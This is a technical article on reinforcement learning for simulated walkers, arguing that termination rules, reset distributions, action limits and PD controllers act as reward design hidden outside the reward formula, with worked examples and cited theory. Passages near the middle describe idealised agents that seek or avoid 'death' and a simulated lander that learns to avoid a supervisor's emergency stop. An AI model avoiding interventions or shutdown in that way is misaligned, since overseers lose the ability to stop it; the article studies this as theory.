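# Termination conditions, reset distributions and action spaces as hidden reward design in simulated locomotion

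## The parts of a training task and the claim that simple rewards are enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and the designer of the task decides what earns it. Researchers use the method to teach simulated bodies to walk, run and jump, and to train controllers in simulation for real legged robots. A physics engine simulates the body by computing how its jointed limbs move under gravity, friction and the torque (turning force) of motors. The program starts out unable to walk and improves over many short attempts.

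To set up a training task, a designer writes a formula for the reward. The designer also decides when an attempt ends, how the next one starts, what the learner senses and which commands it can give. Researchers disagree about how much of their intent designers build into those other decisions. This matters for the well-known claim that complex movement can come from a very simple reward.

### One episode of a simulated walker

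*Walker2D* is a standard practice task in Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's open-source library for defining reinforcement learning tasks. The walker is a two-legged figure that moves only in a vertical plane, so it can go forwards, backwards, up and down but not sideways. It has a torso, two thighs, two lower legs and two feet, joined by six hinges. The goal is to walk to the right.

Each attempt, or episode, begins with a reset. The simulator stands the walker upright and at rest, with its torso 1.25 metres up, and then changes every position and velocity by a random amount of at most 0.005 (in metres, radians, or those units per second). The reset distribution, which is the probability distribution of starting states, is therefore very narrow, so every episode starts from almost the same standing pose.

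The policy, the rule that training will improve, now receives an observation of 17 numbers: the height and lean of the torso, the six joint angles, and nine velocities. The distance travelled is left out by default, which, according to the documentation, can encourage behaviour that does not depend on position. The policy then outputs an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torque at each hinge. The physics engine applies those torques for four steps of 0.002 seconds each, so the policy chooses a new action every 0.008 seconds, or 125 times a second.

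After each command the software pays a reward:

reward = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of the six squared torque commands)

The constant 1 is a survival bonus, which the walker receives at every step in which it has not fallen. Speed is in metres per second. The last term is a small penalty for effort, which comes to 0.006 when all six motors are at full command. A walker that stands still receives about 1 per step, and one that moves at a metre per second receives about 2.

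The cycle repeats until the episode ends. The software ends it at once if the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 metres, the torso leans more than 1 radian (about 57 degrees) from upright, or the simulation breaks down numerically. This is called termination, and it depends on the state the simulation has reached. Otherwise, the software stops the episode after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time. This is called truncation, and it depends only on the clock. A reset follows in either case. The walker never practises getting up, because no episode continues after a fall and none starts with the walker on the floor.

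### The same task in formal terms

Theorists describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states, the available actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution of initial states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The walker's state is the full set of its positions and velocities, and the physics engine supplies the transition rule. If the policy receives only part of the state, the description also includes the set of possible observations and the function that produces them. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) matches each of these parts to a piece of the library's software. The reward function is one of seven parts, and someone has to specify the other six too.

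Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. For the walker, 100 steps is 0.8 seconds, so a fall two or three seconds away has little weight in the present decision. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. A walker pitching forward at speed may earn a high reward at that instant even though its state has a low value, because it is about to hit the ground. The best policy has the highest expected return over starting states drawn from the reset distribution.

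Termination fits this scheme a little awkwardly. Gymnasium needs a function that marks certain states as final, and Towers and colleagues point out that the classical list doesn't include one. The usual solution is to treat the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the walker never leaves and where the reward is always zero. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) uses the same convention. Under this convention, the walker's height limit is partly a rule about reward, because falling below 0.8 metres makes all future rewards zero.

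Truncation carries no such message. The episode could have gone on, and the designer merely stopped watching. Learning algorithms have to respect the difference, because many of them estimate values as they go along. Suppose a step pays reward r and leads to state s′, and let V(s′) be the current estimate of that state's value. The algorithm then moves its estimate for the earlier state towards

r, if the episode terminated at s′;
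r + γV(s′), if it continued or a time limit cut it off.

Bootstrapping means using an estimate in place of rewards not yet seen. Pardo and colleagues reserve bootstrapping at a time limit for cases where the limit is only a training convenience. When the task itself lasts a fixed time, reaching the limit counts as a true ending, and the policy needs to observe the time remaining.

Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a racing car that must complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If crossing the line terminates the episode, the best driver may cross it too fast to avoid hitting a wall a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the software treats the finish as a truncation, the best driver acts as though the race continued and gives up a little time to stay on the track, even though the reward formula can be the same in both versions.

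### The claim

The broadest version of the claim is the hypothesis in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise the reward of an agent acting in its environment. One of the paper's examples is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. That reward doesn't specify how to handle a nut on a wet branch, but a squirrel in a real forest needs that skill to eat. The paper distinguishes this hypothesis from the much weaker statement that one can obtain almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly. Silver and colleagues think abilities will appear without such direct rewards, and that the result may be quite robust to the choice of reward.

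For locomotion, the best-known statement of this claim is in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, a DeepMind study by Heess, TB and colleagues (2017). Its premise is that a simple reward can produce varied and robust movement, provided that the surroundings in which the body trains are varied enough. They reason that obstacles of graded difficulty lead the learner towards solutions it would otherwise struggle to find, and that variety discourages tricks that work in only one setting. They do not claim that varied environments will be sufficient.

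Simple rewards are appealing because hand-tuned rewards are brittle, and it is hard to write a formula for a good jump or a good crouch. If a designer can reward only forward progress and rely on the terrain to elicit these movements, they avoid the laborious and error-prone work of designing a reward for each one.

### The doubt

The claim that simple rewards are enough depends on what "environment" covers. Silver and colleagues define it as everything outside the decision-maker, including the body, the sensors and the motors, and they list uncertain initial states and termination among its dimensions. That definition is sensible for a squirrel, because nobody adjusts its forest to train it. The designer of a simulated walker, however, can keep adjusting its surroundings until the gait looks right. Designers can reward a behaviour directly, or they can build a task in which little else is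 possible. The reward formula may then look simple because preferences that would have complicated it are built into other parts of the task. If so, the hypothesis would fall back to the weak statement it was meant to go beyond.

Locomotion researchers have raised the point themselves. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, wrote that popular benchmark tasks use very narrow starting states and termination conditions to "shape the behavior". Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, take the position of an animator who must translate a design intent into an environment through choices such as starting states, observations, control rate, termination, action space and torque limits. They suggest viewing many of these choices as inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some solutions over others. Park,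 Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, use the broader term "environment shaping" for changes to any part of a task that help learning succeed.

Walker2D gives a concrete reason for this doubt. A designer who wants the robot to walk upright and never crawl could add a reward term that penalises a low torso. Walker2D's reward has no such term. Instead, the episode ends if the torso drops below 0.8 metres. The survival bonus also depends on this limit. Before version 5 of the task, under the default settings, the software gave the bonus on every step, whether the walker was healthy or not; the maintainers later corrected this as a bug. In those older versions, the bonus was a constant in the reward formula, and it favoured staying upright only because a fall ended the episode and prevented further bonuses.

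### Hidden reward design and its two questions

Hidden reward design means any choice outside the reward formula that shapes behavior a reward term would otherwise have to shape. The walker's height limit seems to qualify, but gravity does not, nor does a shin length copied from a real robot. Many other choices are harder to classify. A torque limit may describe a motor, or a designer may have lowered it because the robot moved in an ugly way with a higher limit, and a reader can't tell which from the number in the file.

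The choice of termination condition, reset distribution or action space has an objective effect if it changes which policy is best. If the best policy stays the same but the choice changes which policy training finds, or how quickly, it has a learning effect.

A quiz show is an everyday example of an objective effect. A contestant faces ten questions, earns £100 for each right answer, and may pass on any question. If a wrong answer has no penalty, the best plan is to answer every question and guess when in doubt. If a wrong answer ends the game and the contestant keeps only the winnings so far, a coin-flip guess on the first question risks the chance to earn on the other nine, so passing is often better. The best plan changes because the rule for ending the game changes, even though each right answer earns £100 in both cases.

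A pianist who starts practice each day at the hardest bar of a piece, instead of at the beginning, illustrates a learning effect. The ideal performance stays the same, but the pianist may reach it sooner, or reach it when they otherwise wouldn't have, because the difficult passage gets more attention.

A choice that changes the objective weakens the claim that simple rewards are enough, because the formula alone then misdescribes the task, and a perfect learner given the formula without the choice could end up doing something else. If a choice affects only learning, the formula still describes the task correctly and the choice just helps the learner. This is less damaging to the claim but doesn't settle it, because no one has a perfect learner and designers judge the policy that training produces. If several gaits earn nearly the same return, for example, the starting pose could decide which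 of them appears. A designer who keeps adjusting the pose until the gait looks natural has expressed a preference that isn't in the formula.

The same division applies to terms within the reward formula. Designers often add terms meant only as guidance, such as a reward for getting closer to a goal, but Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) warn in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* that badly chosen terms of this kind can substantially alter the best policy. The designer's intention therefore doesn't determine whether a term affects only learning.

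The two effects are often hard to tell apart in practice because doing so requires knowing the best policy. For a body with 17 observations and six continuous torques, researchers generally have only the policies that training found. If a new termination rule produces a new gait, either effect could explain it. In small problems one can calculate the best policy directly, which is one reason theory is useful here.

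The settings outside the reward formula are "hidden" only in the sense that people overlook them when they describe the task as a reward for moving forward and credit the gait to that reward. The Farama Foundation publishes every setting of its walker. The reward formula contains three adjustable weights. The settings outside it are two limits on height, two limits on lean, the starting height, the size of the random nudge, the duration of each command, the torque range and the time limit. Counting settings is a crude measure, since some may hardly matter and the starting height mostly serves to put the feet on the ground. A fair count would require knowing how a different choice for each setting would have changed the best policy and the trained policy.

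## Theory: why ending an episode acts as a reward

Walker2D's height limit acts as a reward term. In a task small enough to solve by hand, one can calculate the exact reward equivalent to such a rule. This value depends on how much reward the robot could have collected after the fall, so it changes with the policy, the discount factor and the time the robot would need to get up.

### What a terminated episode leaves out

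Suppose a robot falls on step n. If the episode ends there, its return is

G(end) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

If the simulation runs on, the robot collects the same rewards up to the fall and then adds whatever it earns afterwards:

G(continue) = G(end) + γⁿ(rₙ₊₁ + γrₙ₊₂ + …)

The two returns differ only by the last term. Termination is therefore exactly equivalent, for any policy, to letting the simulation continue and setting every later reward to zero. This equivalence justifies the absorbing-state convention, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses.

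The same difference can be written as a single charge at the moment of the fall. Let s′ be the state in which the robot lands, and let V(s′) be the value of carrying on from there, with any later fall charged in the same way. A fall that ends the episode then has the same effect on the expected return as a fall that doesn't end it but pays

r − γV(s′)

instead of r. The implied penalty is the discounted value of the future that the robot loses. If that future is worth less than zero, the penalty turns into a bonus.

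### A runner and a walker

Suppose a robot has two gaits and a discount factor of 0.99. Walking earns a reward of 1 per step and never leads to a fall. Running earns 2 per step but carries a 5 per cent chance of falling at each step. Walking has a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

The value of running depends on what happens after a fall. Suppose first that the robot lies on the ground for ten steps, earns nothing, and then gets up and runs again. Its value V satisfies

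V = 2 + 0.99 × (0.95V + 0.05 × 0.99¹⁰V)

which gives about 136, so running is the better gait. Now suppose that a fall ends the episode. The part of the equation that describes getting up disappears:

V = 2 + 0.99 × 0.95V

Running is now worth about 34, much less than walking. The reward for each step is the same in both versions, so the termination rule alone reversed the preference. Because the calculation involves no learning, this effect comes entirely from the change in the objective.

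We can express the termination rule as a penalty by subtracting an amount p from the reward for each fall in the version where the robot gets up. A penalty of 0.99¹¹ × 33.6, or about 30, lowers the runner's value to 34. The exponent is 11 because the robot loses one step to the fall and ten to lying on the ground. A penalty of about 10.5 would make the two gaits equal in value, so termination is nearly three times as severe as it needs to be to favour walking.

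The figure of 30 applies only to a robot that would have got up and kept running under the same rule. A robot that would have got up and walked forever loses 0.99¹¹ × 100, or about 90. Termination thus takes more reward from a good policy than from a poor one, so the implied penalty, unlike a constant fall penalty in the reward formula, tends to grow during training as the policy improves.

The implied penalty also shrinks as recovery time grows. It would be about 12 if the runner needed 100 steps to get up, and zero if it could never get up, because the fall itself would already have ended its future reward. Termination therefore adds most to the reward formula when the runner could have recovered quickly.

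Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, derived the same quantity for a one-tenth-scale racing car that learns by driving on a real track. After a collision, a separate controller backs the car away from the wall, and driving resumes within a few seconds. Most earlier methods nevertheless treated the collision as a termination. Honda and colleagues call the resulting gap a "hidden collision penalty", and they define it as the expected value of

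γ^(steps to the collision + steps to recover) × value after recovery

In measurements on a simulated copy of the track, the return dropped almost to zero just before a crash when collisions counted as terminations, but by only about a third from its usual level of 26 when it included recovery. A learner trained on the return that included recovery, with one further adjustment to the rewards, also crashed less often, so the harsher implied penalty did not make driving safer.

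The same reasoning applies to Walker2D's height limit. A walker that could crawl at half a metre per second would earn about 0.5 a step from speed alone, a discounted return of roughly 50 at a discount factor of 0.99. The termination rule reduces that return to zero. Whether a given body could learn to crawl has to be tested, and if it couldn't, the limit would reduce its return by much less.

### Adding a constant to every reward

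A constant in the reward is a harmless offset only if the task never ends, though many designers treat it as one regardless. In an endless task, adding c to the reward at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so their order cannot change. In a task that can terminate, it adds c multiplied by the expected discounted number of steps. The order can then change because some policies last longer than others.

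The runner's task shows how much this can matter. We can add a third policy, in which the robot throws itself to the ground as soon as it is upright and earns nothing, and then subtract 3 from the reward on every step, including any spent on the ground.

| Policy | Robot gets up after a fall | Same, minus 3 a step | Fall ends the episode | Same, minus 3 a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 100 | −200 | 100 | −200 |
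| Run | 136 | −164 | 34 | −17 |
| Fall at once | 0 | −300 | 0 | −3 |

When the robot gets up after a fall, the subtraction lowers every policy's total reward by exactly 300, so running remains the best policy. When a fall ends the episode, the same subtraction reverses the ranking. Walking goes from best to worst, and the robot does best by falling immediately, because every further step lowers its total reward. Subtracting a smaller amount, between about 0.8 and 2.1 per step, makes running the best policy, even though falls still end the episode.

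*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. This is true of endless tasks and tasks of fixed duration. If trajectories can end at different times, the constant can change which policies are best. The same problem affects rewards learned from human preferences, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests fixing it by adding explicit zero-reward steps after each ending.

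A related problem affects terms that designers add as guidance. In potential-based shaping, a standard method for this, the designer chooses a function Φ that scores each state, for example by its nearness to a goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode of n steps these additions cancel in pairs, leaving

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The second term depends only on the starting state, so it can't favour one policy over another. The first term shrinks to zero in an endless task but remains in one that terminates, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) identifies it as the term that can change the best policy. Setting Φ to zero in every terminal state prevents this. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the designer has to impose this condition explicitly when a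 program learns Φ from data.

Subtracting 3 from every step is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to 300 everywhere, because 0.99 × 300 − 300 = −3. To make the subtraction harmless in the terminating task, the designer must set Φ to zero after a fall, which makes the penalty on the last step 300 instead of 3. The fallen robot then loses the same discounted total as if it had kept losing 3 a step forever.

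Some designers avoid this problem by using no negative rewards. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) trains a robot using random termination to enforce constraints. Ending an episode cancels later penalties along with later rewards, so a policy that broke a constraint could escape part of the penalty for, say, using too much power. The designers therefore made every reward term non-negative and rewarded the desired behaviour instead of penalising its opposite.

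### Agents that seek or avoid death

The most general version of this result comes from the theory of universal artificial intelligence, which studies idealised agents that no computer could run. The best known is AIXI, which can learn any environment that a computer program could generate. The probabilities AIXI gives to all possible next observations may add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

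They proved that an agent which maximises value behaves as if the missing probability led to a death state that gives a reward of zero forever, even if nobody writes that zero into the model. Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its true environment. If all rewards are non-negative and some available action has a nonzero value, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one exists. The proofs need only a few lines because death has a value of exactly zero, which is lower than the best alternative in the first case and higher than every alternative in the second.

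Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best when they lie between −1 and 0. This surprised Martin and colleagues because in the standard theory, where probabilities add up to one, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences. Here it does, because the implicit reward for death stays at zero while the other rewards move. The implicit reward for the fallen robot in the last column of the table stays at zero in the same way. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward range as a safety device, by building an agent that would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own way.

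Their results for an agent that has to learn its environment apply less well to robot training. Such an agent never observes its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that its surroundings are safe. Along the path it follows, its estimate of the chance of death tends to zero even if the danger is real. A simulated walker doesn't have this problem, because the software resets it after every fall and the training data include the fall.

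Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example very close to the runner and the walker. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction with no reward. With a weight of one half on the first reward, a quarter on the second and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky action is worth 2/3.

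They then question whether the missing probability has to mean death. It could instead mean that the agent's model does not predict what comes next. An agent that treats the gap as ignorance might assume the worst continuation that the possible rewards allow. If the lowest possible reward is zero, that continuation is zero reward forever, and the two interpretations give the same value. In the example, however, the lowest possible reward is 1, so under the ignorance interpretation the risky policy is worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. Only the assumption about what follows the end has changed. A designer who terminates an episode also makes an assumption about what follows, which is always that every later reward is zero.

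### How large a failure penalty has to be

Instead of ending episodes at a fall, a designer could subtract a penalty for falling, but would then have to choose its size, which engineers usually do by trial and error. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) showed that for a broad class of problems some finite penalty is always enough, and that any larger one also works.

They start with a failure set, the states that the system should never enter. Avoiding those states one step at a time isn't enough, because a fall can become unavoidable well before the walker hits the ground. They therefore use the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. Outside the kernel, the system will eventually fail whatever the controller does, even if it hasn't failed yet. A controller is safe if it avoids failure forever from every state in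 the kernel.

The designer's real aim is a constrained problem: to earn the highest return using only safe controllers. The penalised problem drops the restriction and subtracts p on reaching a failure state. Massiani and colleagues call a value function safe if every controller that is best for the penalised problem is both safe and best for the constrained one. They proved that if a doomed system always fails within some fixed number of steps T, any penalty above the following threshold produces a safe value function:

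p* = [ A × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (B − C)/γ − D ] / γᵀ

Here A is the highest reward per step outside the kernel, B is the highest reward for any step that does not end in the kernel, C is the lowest reward for a step that does, and D is the lowest value of any state in the kernel under the constrained problem. The bracket compares the most reward a robot can collect before an unavoidable failure with the least a safe robot can expect. Dividing by γᵀ allows for delay, since the penalty may arrive T steps after the mistake that made it inevitable.

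Suppose a walker earns at least 1 on every safe step, for a discounted total of at least 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. It can also dive forwards, earning up to 6 a step for at most 20 steps before it hits the ground. The penalty threshold is then about 23. If the dive earns only 5 a step, the bracket is slightly negative and no penalty is needed. Massiani and colleagues assume that failure is absorbing, so a penalty of zero means termination alone. Termination alone therefore often prevents falls, but a robot will still fall if the reward over the last few steps is high enough.

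They add that the theorem also holds when failure is not absorbing, but the threshold is higher because it must outweigh whatever reward the system could collect after failing. As in the runner's task, a designer can either end the episode or let it continue and put a larger number in the reward formula.

The required failure penalty can be large. In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a simplified satellite earns 1 a step for being close to its target distance, whatever its speed. Because it can collect this reward while already drifting towards failure, the failure penalty has to reach 111. When the reward instead penalises high speed and thruster use, the failure penalty has to reach 136. Both examples use a discount factor of 0.6, and a lower discount factor makes the problem worse. With a discount factor of 0.9 and 50 steps between the mistake and the failure, dividing by γᵀ multiplies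 the threshold by almost 200. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. Ending the episode when the torso drops below a set height, rather than when it hits the floor, may help in a similar way because it shortens the delay.

The theorem supports both sides of the dispute over simple rewards. Above the threshold the exact penalty doesn't matter, so a termination rule need not hide a finely tuned number. It can simply mean that the agent should never fall if it can avoid it. But someone still has to decide which states count as failure, and the theorem doesn't address that choice. If the failure set includes every posture with the torso below 0.8 metres, for example, the constrained problem itself rules out crawling.

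The guarantee also has limits that matter for legged robots. It covers deterministic systems, and Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to random disturbances only where some controller can still avoid failure with certainty. On rough ground there may be no such controller, and the designer then has to accept some risk. Penalties work badly in that case. In a two-state example with a small permitted risk, any penalty below 10 made certain failure the best choice, and any penalty above 10 ruled failure out. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two was equally good, including the one the designer wanted. It is not known whether the theorem still holds when a neural network approximates the value function, and very large penalties can make learning harder in practice.

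*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) combines failure constraints with entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for varying its actions. The resulting policies keep a margin for error by avoiding states with few safe actions, where a small disturbance could leave them with none.

### Why a time limit is different

If a learner treats a time limit as a termination, it applies the same string of zeros to a robot in perfect health.

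The walker that receives a reward of 1 per step has a true value of 100 at every moment. If training uses episodes of 300 steps and counts each time limit as an ending, the walker's apparent value is less than 10 when ten steps remain and averages about 69 over the whole episode. The learner can't distinguish states that differ in the time remaining, because the pose is the same each time and the observation doesn't include a clock. It therefore averages conflicting estimates, a problem that Pardo and colleagues call state aliasing.

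For a task that is meant to go on indefinitely, their correction is to bootstrap at the limit. The value of a state at time t in an episode cut off at time T is then

v(s) = expected value of [ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γᵀ⁻ᵗ⁻¹r_T + γᵀ⁻ᵗ v(s_T) ]

The last term represents all the reward the robot would have collected after the cut, and a learner that treats truncation as termination leaves it out. The one-step target r + γV(s′) includes an estimate of it. Pardo and colleagues call this correction partial-episode bootstrapping and found that it substantially improved learning on several control tasks.

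Whether to bootstrap at the time limit is a choice of objective, as a small example from Pardo and colleagues shows. A robot starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and it receives a reward of −1 on every later step. If the episode truly ends after a fixed number of steps and the robot can observe the time left, the best policy is to wait and jump on the last step. If the task has no end, jumping gives a return of 1 − 99 = −98 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the robot should never jump. Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged hopper, which learned to throw itself forwards just before the limit to gain a little distance.

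The correction applies to any stop that the designer imposes for reasons outside the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor who could press an emergency stop. Even with the added reward fixed at zero, marking the stops as terminations made the lander avoid them and lose the ability to land, so the paper bootstraps at the stops instead.

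Bootstrapping can err in the other direction, by overvaluing behaviour that leads to failure. Honda and colleagues tested a version of their racing car that treated each collision as a time limit and carried on from the recovered position as if no time had passed. The car drove too aggressively and crashed in every evaluation run. The same treatment would give the runner a value of 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, compared with 136 when a fall loses it ten steps and 34 when a fall ends the episode.

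## Theory: what starting states, actions and observations can change

Ending an episode changes the rewards a policy can collect. The reset distribution instead changes how much each state counts in training, and the action space and observations change which policies the robot can use. Each of these three settings can change the best policy, but only under some conditions.

### Starting states

Suppose a policy receives the full state and may respond to each state in any way. A theorem in *Reinforcement Learning* then guarantees that a single policy has the highest possible value from every state. This policy uses only the present state, and also using the time or the past would not improve it. The best action in mid-stride is the same whether the episode began there or the robot walked there, because the return from that point depends only on what happens next.

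Training tries to raise an average over the reset distribution μ:

J(π) = Σ μ(s) V(s)

Here π is the policy, V(s) is its value from state s, and the sum runs over all starting states. A policy with the highest value from every state also has the highest average value, whatever μ is. But a narrow reset distribution leaves more policies tied for best. For example, Walker2D's episodes never include time on the floor, so a policy's behaviour there has no effect on J.

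The same objective can also be written as a sum over the states the robot visits:

J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) r(s)

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(s₀ = s) + γ Pr(s₁ = s) + γ² Pr(s₂ = s) + …]

In these formulas, r(s) is the average reward the policy earns in state s, and d(s) is the share of discounted time it spends there when episodes start from μ. The policy gradient, which many algorithms use to improve a policy, also weights states by d(s) (Peng and van de Panne, 2016, *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*). A state the robot rarely visits therefore contributes little to each update.

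These weights can change which policy is best when no available policy is best from every starting state. Suppose the only adjustable setting in a robot's policy is its stride length, which stays the same on all ground. Long strides have a return of 10 on the flat and 2 on a slope, and short strides have 7 and 6. If a fraction p of episodes start on the flat and the rest start on the slope, long strides average 2 + 8p and short strides average 6 + p, so long strides are better only if p is above 4/7. A policy that could adjust its stride to the ground would use long strides on the flat and short ones on the slope for any p between 0 and 1.

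Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, likewise warn that the best policy in a restricted class for one reset distribution may perform badly under another. A neural network with hundreds of thousands of weights restricts the policy much less than a single stride length does, so for simulated robots, a shortage of data is probably a more common problem than a restricted policy class.

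One of Kakade and Langford's examples is a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. With 50 states, an agent that starts at the left and acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and it gets no reward to learn from until then. If some episodes start one state from the goal, a random action succeeds a third of the time. The agent can then estimate the value of that state and use the estimate to learn about the state before it. Moving right is the best policy wherever episodes start, so the starting states affect only learning.

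Training can also make a policy visit some states much less often. In a two-state example, Kakade and Langford began with a policy that spent 20 per cent of its time in the second state. As the policy improved in the first state, it stayed there more, and the share of time it spent in the second fell to about one in ten million. Progress stalled because the learner had almost no experience of the second state.

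Their remedy is a restart distribution, which lets the designer start episodes from states of their choosing. They also bounded how far the result can fall short. Let D be the distribution of starts that the designer cares about, and μ the one used in training. Suppose training has stalled, in the sense that no other policy's choices would improve on the current ones by more than ε on average over the states visited. Then, with returns multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on the scale of a single reward,

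J_D(best policy) − J_D(trained policy) ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² × max over s of [ d\*(s)/μ(s) ]

The numerator d\*(s) is the share of discounted time that the best policy spends in state s when it starts from D. The ratio measures the mismatch between the states the best policy visits and the states where training episodes start. If the best gait spends 2 per cent of its time in a certain pose and 2 per cent of training episodes start there, the ratio for that pose is 1. If only 0.1 per cent of episodes start there, the ratio is 20. If no episodes start there, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

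*On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that uniform starts keep the mismatch no larger than the number of states. That limit is of little use for a walker with 17 observations, since dividing each into only ten bands gives 10¹⁷ combinations. Starting near the states that the best policy visits keeps the mismatch far smaller. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same conclusion from the bound, and adds that some of those states lie close to high rewards, which makes exploration easier.

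The bound is too loose to predict how well a particular robot will walk. At a discount factor of 0.99, it multiplies ε by 10,000 and then by the mismatch ratio. An infinite ratio doesn't imply failure, because a policy can reach the important poses without starting in them. A tighter version of the bound accounts for this by replacing μ(s) with how often the trained policy visits s, which also removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

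Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ from prior knowledge of where the best policy tends to go. For a walking robot, that means knowing what good walking looks like. Peng and van de Panne used such knowledge openly. They started each episode at a random point in a reference motion and also rewarded the robot for following that motion closely. A designer who used the same starts but rewarded only forward speed would be supplying an example of good walking that doesn't appear in the reward formula.

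### Limits on actions

A limit on actions removes some policies from the set available to the robot. For example, a robot at a ditch might get a return of 10 by jumping over it, which takes 80 newton-metres of torque at the knee, or 6 by walking round. If the designer caps the torque at 60, the robot has to walk round. Without the cap, a penalty of more than 4 for jumping would lead to the same choice. Only an infinite penalty would have the same effect as the cap in every task, because a forbidden action could increase the return by any amount.

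The cap and the penalty still differ during training, because a learner can try the jump under the penalty but not under the cap. Designers can also change the cap as training proceeds. Reda and colleagues favour starting with a high torque limit, so that the learner can find a good way of moving, and then lowering it to obtain more natural motion. The final limit determines which policy is best, and the earlier limits affect only learning.

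The command rate is a similar limit. Walker2D's policy holds each command for four simulation steps. A policy that chose a new command at every step could produce the same gaits by repeating each command four times, if it kept count of the steps, but the slower policy can't produce every gait that the faster one can.

*Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) defines action space shaping, by analogy with reward shaping, as changing the available actions to make learning easier. Its examples come from video games such as *Minecraft*, where designers often remove the "backward" button because an untrained agent would otherwise waste time jittering back and forth. Kanervisto and colleagues warn that removing actions may restrict what an agent can do. How much it does so depends on how well the remaining actions can substitute for the removed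 ones. In one of their *Doom* set-ups, the agent can turn left but not right, so it can still face any direction, but some turns take longer.

### Target angles and the PD controller

Many locomotion policies output target joint angles instead of torques. A PD controller (short for proportional-derivative) turns each target into a torque:

τ = k_p × (q_target − q) − k_d × q̇

Here q is the joint's present angle and q̇ is its speed. The gain k_p acts like the stiffness of a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and k_d acts like a damper. The designer can centre the targets on a default pose:

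q_target = q_default + α × a

The policy outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and α sets the target range. Suppose k_p is 40 newton-metres per radian, α is 0.25 radians, and the default pose is a comfortable stance.

Standing is then very easy, because a policy that always outputs zero sets every target to the default pose, and the controller holds the robot near it if the gains are high enough to support its weight. Under torque control, the same zeros leave the joints limp and the robot collapses. *DecAP* (Sood, Sun and colleagues, 2023) names this stable reference as a major reason why learning with position targets needs less data. The drawback, as Reda and colleagues point out, is that a policy can learn one constant set of targets, stand still and collect the survival bonus.

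Other motions become impossible. When the joint is at rest in the default pose, the largest torque the policy can command is k_p × α, or 10 newton-metres. If a jump needs 25 at that moment, no output will produce it, even if the motor could. *ImpedanceMimic* (Jammot and Özdil, 2026) derives the general condition for a policy that follows a reference motion: k_p must be at least the largest required torque divided by α. The jump would therefore need a gain of at least 100 or a wider target range.

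The restriction tightens as the joint moves away from its default pose. If the knee is at rest 1 radian beyond that pose, the available torques run from −50 to −30 newton-metres, and all of them straighten the knee. Momentum may carry the knee through that angle, but the robot can't hold a lifted leg folded there. In effect, the target range imposes an infinite penalty on every torque outside a band that shifts with the joint's angle and speed. The reward formula itself contains no penalty on high steps.

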